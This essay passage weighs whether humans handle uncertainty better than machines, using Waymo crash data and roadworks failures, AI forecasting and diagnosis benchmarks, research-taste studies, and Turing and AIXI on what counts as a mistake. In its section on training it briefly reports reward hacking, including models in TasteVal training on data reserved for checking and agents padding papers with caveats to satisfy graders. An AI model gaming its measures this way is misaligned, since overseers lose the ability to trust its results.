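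In heavy traffic there may be no gap of 8.7 seconds for half an hour, and a car that waited for one would block everybody behind it. Engineers can increase the penalty for waiting as time passes. But if the penalty were 300 points instead of 1, the car would accept the 7-second gap, and that gap's 2.3% risk of a crash is far too high. Engineers might instead have the car edge forward, as Fairfield describes, or take a different route.

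People turn left without calculating any of this. In Hancock and Caird's *The Left Turn* (1993), drivers in a simulator faced streams of oncoming traffic at seven speeds, with gaps of seven sizes, from 3 to 9 seconds, and turned when they felt it was safe. The software calculates explicitly instead of relying on this feeling. It needs only one general rule, to take the path with the lowest expected cost. The probabilities incorporate the driver's knowledge, which Levy and Murnane saw little hope of writing down.

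### Crash rates

We can judge whether the method works on real roads by crash rates, but the rates for human drivers and driverless cars are hard to compare. People report only about half of their crashes to the police, while American regulators long required driverless-car companies to log even a scrape entering a car park. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund, tried to correct for this difference in reporting in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

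Its researchers took the companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and cases where the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or no real crash had happened. This left 736 crashes. Based on the damage and injuries, they judged that only 22% were crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police. Waymo cars with no human driver had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or about 1.3 per million miles, which was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places over the same period. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, and crashes involving no other vehicle were 85% less frequent.

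Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers many more miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. The two sources differ a good deal from city to city.

| City | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
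|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |
| All cities studied | 68% fewer | 82% fewer |

Austin is the only place where Waymo's cars did worse than human drivers, but the IIHS sample there was small because Waymo had begun limited operation in the city only in 2024. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the later crash figure is much better, though it counts only crashes with injuries.

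Waymo's cars had similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the human benchmark is much higher in San Francisco (6.71) than in Phoenix (1.95). The 90% reduction in San Francisco is therefore mostly due to a high estimate of how often people crash there. Waymo adjusts the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. This correction is sensible, but it makes the result depend heavily on the accuracy of the human benchmark.

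The crashes most like the left turn are those between vehicles at junctions. Waymo's cars had 15 of these with injuries, while the benchmark predicts 404, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end crashes, the reduction was only 48%, from a predicted 169 to 88. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include cases where a person drives into a robotaxi stopped at a red light. Better software could prevent some of those, for example by braking more gently, but even a perfect driver could not avoid them all.

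### What the averages leave out

Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures. Its researchers published their method in a peer-reviewed journal, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and anyone can download the crash data, but they still had to make many choices. One was to raise the human injury crash rate to allow for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people never report. Even without that correction, the injury crash rate for Waymo's cars would be about three-quarters lower than the rate for human drivers.

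A sceptic might object that the human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and that premise 2 was presumably not about them. Nobody records how many miles alert and sober people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate. But to match Waymo's average, their rate of injury crashes would have to be 82% lower than that of human drivers as a whole. Some careful drivers may well achieve this, but that is a much narrower claim than saying people drive better than machines.

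The conditions are limited too. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, the benchmark excludes freeways, and the comparison does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. Quartz (2026) reported in July that some analysts also pointed out that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. In the previous section's terms, Waymo has made the world smaller by choosing where to drive. A person with a new licence may legally drive to an unfamiliar town in a snowstorm, and will usually get there.

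*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports two further doubts from Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The first is that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by cars that differ from today's. The averages could understate the current cars' safety as easily as overstate it, but they are a poor guide to a new fault. The second is that remote staff help when a car runs into problems. "It is not autonomous driving," Reimer said, and the human part of the system may matter most in the unusual situations that interest the sceptics. The crash rates measure the combined performance of the cars and staff, so they do not show how well the software would do alone.

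It is also unclear how far Waymo's record applies to other driverless cars. The IIHS researchers found 89 police-reportable crashes involving Waymo's cars (25 of them during supervised driving), compared with 50 and 10 for its rivals Cruise and Zoox. But only Waymo published its mileage, so nobody can calculate the other companies' crash rates. Per mile, Cruise might have been far more dangerous than Waymo or somewhat less dangerous. At least one other company's car clearly did badly. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the state banned the company from further tests there. Waymo's figures prove that a machine can drive more safely than the average person in some cities, but not that every company's machine does.

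### Floods, school buses and roadworks

Waymo's cars are safe drivers, but they have made some strange mistakes. In San Antonio, an empty car drove onto a flooded road, and the current swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars in May 2026, according to the trade site SelfDrivingCars360. (A recall of this kind usually means a software update, which doesn't require taking the cars to a garage.) The depth of water on a flooded road is a good example of a hidden fact, because the surface looks much the same whether the water is shallow or deep. People also misjudge the depth, and some drown as a result.

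Waymo's failures to stop for school buses are harder to excuse, because the rule is clear and following it requires no delicate judgement about local custom. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus stops and flashes its red lights, since children may be crossing. Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta drove past such buses, which led to a software recall in December 2025. The cars failed either to recognise that the rule applied or to act on it.

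The failures that did Waymo the most damage were at freeway roadworks. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. From early April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway roadworks more than a dozen times in California and Arizona, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who described a car going through cones, swerving around large trucks and speeding away from the police. Waymo stopped its freeway service in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June.

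Quartz (2026) reported two causes. In some cases the software did not detect the closure signs, and in others it gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Expected penalties can explain the second cause. Suppose a truck comes close to the car, and staying in the lane carries a 1% risk of a scrape with a penalty of 1,000 points, or 10 points on average. If the penalty for entering a closed lane is only 5 points, the car will steer between the cones, but if it is 500, the car will stay in its lane or slow down. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but with the lower penalty the car may drive towards people repairing the road.

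The repair did not last. Waymo said in its recall report to the federal road-safety regulator (NHTSA, 2026) that it began updating the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Holt (2026) reported the return on 29 July in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them, which is known as a traffic break.

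On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban covers the company's permits for both passenger service and driverless testing (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering roadworks where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). Waymo pointed out that the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but still stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, which it had been offering in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California ban*, 2026).

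The restriction was still in force on 18 November 2026 and will remain until Waymo can show the DMV that its corrections work. Meanwhile, the company is testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its cars still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

This is roughly the reverse of what people in the industry expected. *RoboTruckers* reports the common view that automated vehicles do better on highways, where pedestrians are rare and speeds vary less, than on city streets. That is probably true on an ordinary day. But in unusual conditions, a car at 65 miles per hour has less time to interpret the situation, and a mistake can be much worse.

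### How far premise 2 survives

Premise 2, that humans cope better with uncertainty, is false as a claim about average crash rates in the places where Waymo operates. The doubts about the benchmark are real, but its errors would have to be very large, and nearly all in the same direction, to reverse a difference of 82%, especially since IIHS found a similar difference for injury crashes using a different method. City driving is full of missing and ambiguous information, and a car that handled it badly would not have 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

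The premise is partly true for improvised situations, where somebody has changed the usual rules of the road for the day with cones or a row of police cars. Most drivers who come to a closed ramp understand that it is closed, even if they have never seen that arrangement of cones, because they know what roadworks are for and can picture the people working behind them. A count of Waymo's incidents can't show how much better people are, because that comparison also requires knowing how often people drive into closed roadworks per mile. But it is a bad sign that three cars from one fleet entered the same closure on one day. The cars run much the same software, so a situation that one car mishandles is likely to cause the same mistake in the next.

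*RoboTruckers* argues that machines are getting better at learning rules but have trouble knowing when to bend them, and that driving depends on local custom and on communication with other people that robots may never fully grasp. The chapter mentions accidents that automated vehicles caused by keeping too strictly to the rules, such as by driving at the posted speed limit. But most of Waymo's recent failures did not come from following rules too rigidly. Its cars passed school buses when they should have stopped and entered closed roads, because they either missed the facts that made a rule apply or gave the wrong weight to breaking it.

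The chapter also appeals to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that knowing thoroughly how cars work cannot replace a driver's skill. This is a much bigger problem for hand-written rules than for a network that learns from examples.

Fleets also have an advantage that partly makes up for repeating their mistakes. A successful update improves thousands of cars within days or weeks, whereas a person who learns to recognise a closed ramp improves only their own driving. But it is hard to know whether an update has worked. Waymo's engineers thought in the summer that they had dealt with roadworks, but the cars were entering them again by November. Unusual situations are so varied that engineers may correct the software for one arrangement of cones but not for the next.

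This gives little support to premise 3, that the human lead will last. In 2004 the hard case was a left turn across traffic, and injury crashes at junctions are now among those that Waymo's cars avoid best. A closed freeway ramp is a better example for sceptics today, because the cars of 2026 handle it badly. But anyone who claims that machines will always handle it badly needs a reason that would not have applied equally well to the left turn.

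## Other tasks that require judgement under uncertainty

Driving could be an unusual case, because Waymo's engineers have worked on that one skill for well over a decade and their cars have sensors that no person has. If people cope better with uncertainty than machines, they should do better at other tasks with missing or ambiguous facts, such as predicting elections, diagnosing patients and deciding which experiment to run next. In 2026 researchers compared machines with human experts on all three kinds of task.

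### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test of judgement under uncertainty because nobody knows what will happen, but afterwards forecasters can be scored exactly on the probability they gave to what did happen. The website Metaculus collects forecasts on questions such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and scores them once the answer is known.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, is open to people and to bots (programs that gather news and use language models to turn it into probabilities). In September 2026 an AI won the cup for the first time and another AI came second, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Bots had done much worse a year earlier. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 cup. Most entrants skipped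 many of the questions, however, and the bot also came 37th among the 51 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of them.

That bot was a general-purpose model with a news search, but specialised companies build most of the leading bots. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with one such company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, when AI held five of the top ten places in the cup, de Neufville thought they were close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026).

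With more than a thousand entrants, the winner of a single cup may owe a good deal to luck. Metaculus also runs a more careful comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters answers the same questions as a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score for each round. The last column below converts each average into a forecast by the other team, assuming the professionals had given a probability of 80% to what happened.

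| Round | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast by the bots |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The summer 2026 result is a statistical tie between the professionals and the best bots, since two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The tie does not extend to bots in general, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, though the number of people in the top ten fell from nine to six in one season.

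A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, has produced similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous critic, objects in *The Copier Line* that on some questions the forecasters first see the price in a prediction market, itself a forecast. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and none reliably beat that price. If Dominus is right, parity on these questions may mean little more than that people and machines both stay close to the market. The objection doesn't help the sceptic, though, because the superforecasters didn't reliably beat the price either.

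A more informal test has a similar problem. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, found that the startup's AI predicted companies' quarterly earnings more accurately than analysts did 40 times out of 50. Luck alone would very rarely produce that result. But companies usually report somewhat more than analysts predict, so adding a little to every analyst estimate might also have beaten the analysts well over half the time.

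All these tests use questions that events will settle. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on such questions and asks how far this success extends to other kinds of question. One such kind is the conditional forecast, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody finds out what would have happened had they won. A machine or a person could therefore be bad at these forecasts for years before anyone noticed.

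### Diagnosis

Doctors rarely get all the facts at once, so they have to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop looking. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a test of this skill published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft's AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

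On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, and the physicians, who could use reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. The emergency cases are the fairer comparison. A medical journal publishes a case partly because it is strange, which favours whoever has read the most, and a generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist. MAI-DxO's lead was still large on the emergency cases, at 33 percentage points compared with 47.

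A simulation leaves out much of a doctor's work. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and sometimes lie. An experienced doctor may also notice that someone looks ill before any test confirms it. The scoring requires cases with a known diagnosis, but many real complaints never get one. So the study is strong evidence that a machine can choose well which missing fact to look for next, but weaker evidence about how well it would do on a hospital ward.

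### Which experiment to run next

Research involves a similar choice, but with many more possible next steps. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments in AI research. The model being tested described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same for every participant, then wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results, so programming skill gave no advantage. The eight tasks covered subjects such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing within five days.

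The human comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert could first be paid to read up on the field, and then worked under the same limits and with the same coding agent as the models. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2.

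The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4, from 2023. The multiplier, which measures how quickly a model gets to a result, had doubled about every three months for the leading models since December 2025. But the quality of the final result, relative to the expert's, doubled only about every 15 months and did not accelerate.

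The models also tended not to check how much of a result was due to chance. The strongest human experts began by rerunning the same experiment to see how much the result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did this, so it could mistake luck for progress. The models' lack of originality did not set them apart from the experts, though. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no component that was new to the literature in any of them, or in any of the experts' submissions.

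Each of these tasks has a clear score, which gives the models an important advantage. To see how much this mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks. The multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts might also have slowed down, since they never tried this version. But the drop is what one would expect if the models depend heavily on being able to check their progress.

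### Research without a score

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents no score to work towards. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 received the central questions of two good unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further money for computing to produce a paper fit for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

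Nine of the 11 colleagues who made predictions beforehand thought the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired nearly every fault themselves. They failed instead at deciding what was worth doing. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats to the paper instead of designing a better study.

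Jaffe and Sherburn tested the same model as *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8, but got a very different result. In *TasteVal*, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when choosing experiments, so it was almost as efficient as the best expert on each task. When Jaffe and Sherburn gave it open questions and no score, it wrote papers that experts thought poor. The two studies differ in other ways, and two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have also come out since. However, GPT-5.6 Sol made much the same mistakes on one of the two questions.

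Judging other people's research plans is also hard for models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Another human expert would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time, which is also far from perfect. The test has no standard for the better proposal other than researchers' preferences, so its design favours people.

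Older results on paid work fit this pattern. In August 2025 the AI evaluator METR compared automatic tests with human review on 18 tasks from open-source software projects. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of attempts, but reviewers found none of its code ready to use as it was, because of poor formatting, thin test coverage and other faults that the tests did not measure. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, has people judge whether a client would accept an agent's work on 240 freelance projects. At launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are weak evidence of what machines can do now, but they are better evidence of how much a stated test can miss.

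### Why training favours checkable tasks

In 2026 AI systems found computer-checked proofs of some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, including the Riemann hypothesis. Yet such systems may have trouble deciding whether a research paper is finished, largely because of how companies train them.

A language model first learns from a vast amount of text. Companies then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Suppose it tries a maths problem eight times and gets the right answer twice. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences.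 It needs only a checker, not an explanation of why an attempt worked, so it can be repeated for as many problems as the checker can mark.

A program can check mathematics and much of programming with little compute and hardly any mistakes, but research papers are judged by groups of busy experts who disagree. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run.

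Disagreement makes learning slower, and a simple model shows by how much. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers with probability *q* and makes mistakes at random. The number of comparisons needed to learn a preference then grows in proportion to:

1 / (2*q* − 1)²

A judge who is right 77% of the time, the human figure in *TASTE*, needs about 3.4 times as many comparisons as a perfect judge. One that is right 60% of the time, like Fable 5, needs 25 times as many. This is expensive but not an absolute barrier, since a company can pay for more comparisons. Mistakes that aren't random are a more serious problem. If a judge always prefers longer answers, more comparisons will only reinforce the model's training to write long answers.

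Companies can extend the method to less well-defined tasks by having a language model mark each attempt against a list of written criteria. The criteria for a research paper might include whether it discusses its limitations, cites related work and tests its method against a rival. This makes it practical to mark many thousands of attempts, even though no program could check a paper as a whole.

But the model learns to satisfy the list. A paragraph of limitations takes a minute to write and might earn as many points as an experiment that takes two days. Heylighen connects this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. Teachers judged by exam results teach to the exam, and scientists judged by the number of their publications split their work into more and thinner papers. In AI, exploiting a flaw in the measure is called reward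 hacking. It happens with exact scores too. In *TasteVal*, the most common violation was training on data reserved for checking. The auditors could throw out those entries because the rules clearly forbade this, but it is much harder to establish that a paper has too many caveats.

There is some reason to expect better graders. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' own review never recommended acceptance. If models can recognise bad research before they can produce good research, companies could use that ability to train them to do better research. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. It is also unclear whether training on one loose task helps much with the next. In the discussion of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, one of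 its developers thought that models would probably be much stronger already if training carried over in this way.

### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

AI models also get some questions with definite answers wrong, so loose standards do not explain every weakness. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that have definite answers and that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

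Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. They arranged the questions in groups of four that differed only in details such as names or layout, and estimated how often a model would get all four right four times in a row. The five best models averaged 86%. If each answer had independently had a 97% chance of being right, all 16 would have been right only about 60% of the time. The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

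This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to leave a machine to work alone, but it isn't clear that people would do better. Human volunteers with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models, and nobody asked them to answer the same question four times. If their errors were independent, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a set of earlier models had got wrong, which puts the machines at a disadvantage, but they also dropped any that fewer than three of four volunteers could solve, which raises the human score.

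Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, mostly from misjudging positions or miscounting objects. Before the final selection, the volunteers did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did the reverse, which looks much like Moravec's paradox. More thinking time did not help much with vision either. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had less time to think, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on vision.

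Some of the models' errors involved uncertainty. In 16% of wrong answers, the error involved an object that was partly hidden or overlapped another, so the model had to infer what it could not see. But most of the facts were visible. In another 8% of wrong answers, someone had changed a detail and the model gave the solution to a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise, a mistake people usually make when they read too quickly.

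### Where the human lead is now

In about a year, the best forecasting bots went from trailing people by 20 points to tying with them. If machines could not handle uncertainty itself, they should do worst at forecasting, because the most important facts do not exist yet. The results on diagnosis and Waymo's crash rates also suggest that machines can handle uncertainty. Premise 2 therefore needs to be narrower. People still seem to do better at some simple visual tasks and at work such as open-ended research, where success depends on standards that nobody has written down.

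AI models are quickly closing the gap with humans in vision. On the vision questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the consistency score of Anthropic's Fable models rose from 30.5% for version 5.1 to 62.4% for version 5.2, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 90.2%. These scores come from one set of questions, many with artificial images, but they give little reason to think humans will keep their lead in perception.

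Progress on tasks judged by unwritten standards is harder to measure, for the same reason that it is harder to train models on them. Research judgement has no equivalent of the forecasting table, only a few small studies of models that companies have since replaced. A sceptic has the best chance of defending premise 3, that the human lead will last, on these tasks. It would help to show that experts still reject the work of much stronger models on open questions, even with better graders.

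## What a mistake is when the standard is loose

The claim that a superintelligence would make no mistakes depends on a standard for what counts as a mistake. Nobody has written down that standard for tasks such as writing a research paper or running a conference.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

In 1950 Turing considered the opposite complaint, that machines could never truly think because, among other things, they could not make mistakes. He first replied, "Are they any the worse for that?" He then distinguished two kinds of error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine do something its designers did not intend. An error of conclusion is a false output, which a machine in perfect working order can produce. For example, it might type "0 = 1" repeatedly. It might also draw general conclusions from examples, and Turing expected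 any method for doing this to give wrong results occasionally.

A calculator seems infallible because it gives a wrong answer only when something breaks, but a system that learns from examples can give one even when nothing has broken. When Waymo's cars drove into roadworks, their computers may well have carried out every instruction correctly.

Turing added that errors of conclusion can arise only when the output has a meaning. "0 = 1" is false because the symbols stand for numbers and equality. Similarly, someone has to know what a conference programme is supposed to achieve to find an error in it.

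Three years earlier, Turing (1947) had made a bolder claim in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, telling the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* explains that he was answering an argument based on theorems from the 1930s, which showed that no mechanical method can correctly settle every mathematical question. Some people concluded that mathematicians must be more than machines, because they seem to see truths that a given machine cannot prove. Turing replied that this comparison was unfair, because a machine that must never be wrong has to leave some questions unanswered, whereas mathematicians try out new techniques and sometimes make mistakes. If the machine may make mistakes too, the theorems do not put it at a disadvantage.

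The remark is less general than it sounds. The AI systems that proved famous conjectures in 2026 could try any number of bad ideas, because a proof checker rejected the ones that failed. The final proofs were reliable even though the search was full of errors. But this works only with a checker, and loosely defined tasks don't have one.

### The commuter's two routes

People use the word "mistake" in two senses. A mistake given what was known is a choice made when the agent could have identified a better one at the time. A mistake in hindsight is a choice that turned out worse than an alternative, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it.

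Suppose a commuter can drive to work by route A or route B. Each takes 30 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed. Route A is jammed on 30% of days and route B on 40%, independently of each other. The commuter cannot find out about today's traffic before leaving.

| Route A | Route B | Share of days | Faster route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% | Neither |
| Clear | Jammed | 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% | A |
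| Jammed | Clear | 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% | B |
| Jammed | Jammed | 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% | Neither |

An idealised agent that wants to get to work quickly always takes route A. On 18% of days it sits in a jam while route B is clear, so if it drives five days a week, it makes a mistake in hindsight about once a week. It never makes a mistake given what it knew when it chose. A commuter who takes route B on a whim and finds it clear while A is jammed has made a bad choice that happened to turn out well.

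Three quantities help describe this. Expected loss is another name for the expected cost that a driverless car calculates. If the loss is travel time, it is 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 36 minutes for route A and 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 38 minutes for route B. Regret is how much greater the loss from the choice made is than the loss from the choice that turned out best. Always taking A leads to a regret of 20 minutes on 18% of days, or an average of 3.6 minutes a day. Always taking B leads to an average of 5.6 minutes a day. The lowest achievable error rate is the smallest share of wrong choices that any method could make with the information available. If a wrong choice means taking the slower route, that rate is 18% here.

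No amount of intelligence would reduce that 18%. A superintelligence that knew only the two percentages would choose the same route as a commuter with a pocket calculator, and would be stuck in the same jams. This is irreducible uncertainty, and the only remedy is more information. Suppose a radio station reports each morning whether route A is jammed, and is right 90% of the time. The best policy is then to take B when the report says there is a jam and A when it doesn't. The commuter now chooses wrongly in two cases:

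- The report is wrong about a jam, and B is jammed: 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2.8% of days.
- The report misses a jam, and B is clear: 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 1.8% of days.

Together these make 4.6%, about a quarter of the earlier figure. The cheap radio also cuts the average journey from 36 minutes to just over 33, and no amount of extra thinking could have achieved either reduction.

It is harder to say what an agent "could have identified" when it was limited by thinking rather than information. A chess player can see the whole board but cannot work through every possible game. Turing warned against assuming that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Nearly every losing move is a mistake given what was known if we allow the player unlimited thinking time, but many are not if we allow only three minutes. A superintelligence would do better than people under the three-minute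 limit because it could work out much more in that time, but there would still be some limit to what it could work out.

### A train to catch

The best route also depends on what the commuter wants to avoid. Suppose a jam on route A adds 25 minutes instead of 20, while route B stays the same. Route A is still slightly faster on average, at 37.5 minutes compared with 38. But if the commuter is driving to catch a train that leaves in 52 minutes, route B is better. A jam on route A makes the journey 55 minutes, so the commuter would miss the train on 30% of days. A jam on route B makes it only 50 minutes, so the commuter would never miss it.

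| Standard | Route A | Route B | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average travel time | 37.5 minutes | 38 minutes | A |
| Chance of missing the train | 30% | 0% | B |

Taking route A every day is faultless by the first standard and a serious mistake by the second, even though the roads and the commuter's knowledge of them are the same in both cases. An observer who saw only the driving would have to ask about the train to tell whether the commuter was making a mistake.

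Real commuters care about both standards, and also about petrol and boredom. Unless they can say how many minutes of travel are worth a 1% chance of missing the train, there may be no fact about which route is best. Heylighen's example of buying a product has the same difficulty.

### What an idealised agent has to be given

The best action for an idealised agent is defined only relative to its goals, starting beliefs and information. In the example, the goal was to save time, the starting beliefs were the two percentages and the information was any radio report. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter aimed to leave as little as possible to choice when he introduced AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect learner, in 2000. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), treats AIXI as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

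AIXI starts with every world that a computer program could simulate, and gives each a probability that depends on the length of the shortest program for it. Each extra binary digit halves the probability, so a world that needs ten more digits starts out about a thousand times less likely. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action, observes the result and receives a reward. It then raises the probability of the worlds in which that result and reward were likely, lowers the others, and chooses as its next action the one with the highest expected total reward across all of them. No real computer could do this exactly, though programs can approximate it.

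Even AIXI makes mistakes in hindsight. Genewein and colleagues note that it does not get the highest reward in every world. Hutter's theory guarantees that no other agent gets a higher expected reward when the average uses AIXI's own starting probabilities. Genewein and colleagues also describe superintelligence, which would fall short of AIXI, as neither omniscient nor omnipotent.

AIXI's goal is supplied from outside, as a reward. Somebody must also decide how much a reward next year counts compared with one today, and Genewein and colleagues say that this has no uniquely correct answer for tasks with no fixed end. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to many other goals, but relies on a technical condition, continuity, to ensure that a best way of acting exists. Without it, there may be no best way. Suppose an immortal owns one bottle of a wine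 that always improves. Drinking it is worth 1/2 after one year, 2/3 after two years, 3/4 after three, and so on, and never drinking it is worth nothing. Whenever the owner opens the bottle, waiting another year would have been better, but waiting forever is the worst choice. No agent, however intelligent, can always pick the best action for this goal.

The starting beliefs cause more trouble. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so a world that is simple in one language may be complicated in another. For an agent that only makes predictions, this hardly matters in the long run, because changing the language changes the total number of errors by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee, because it also has to act.

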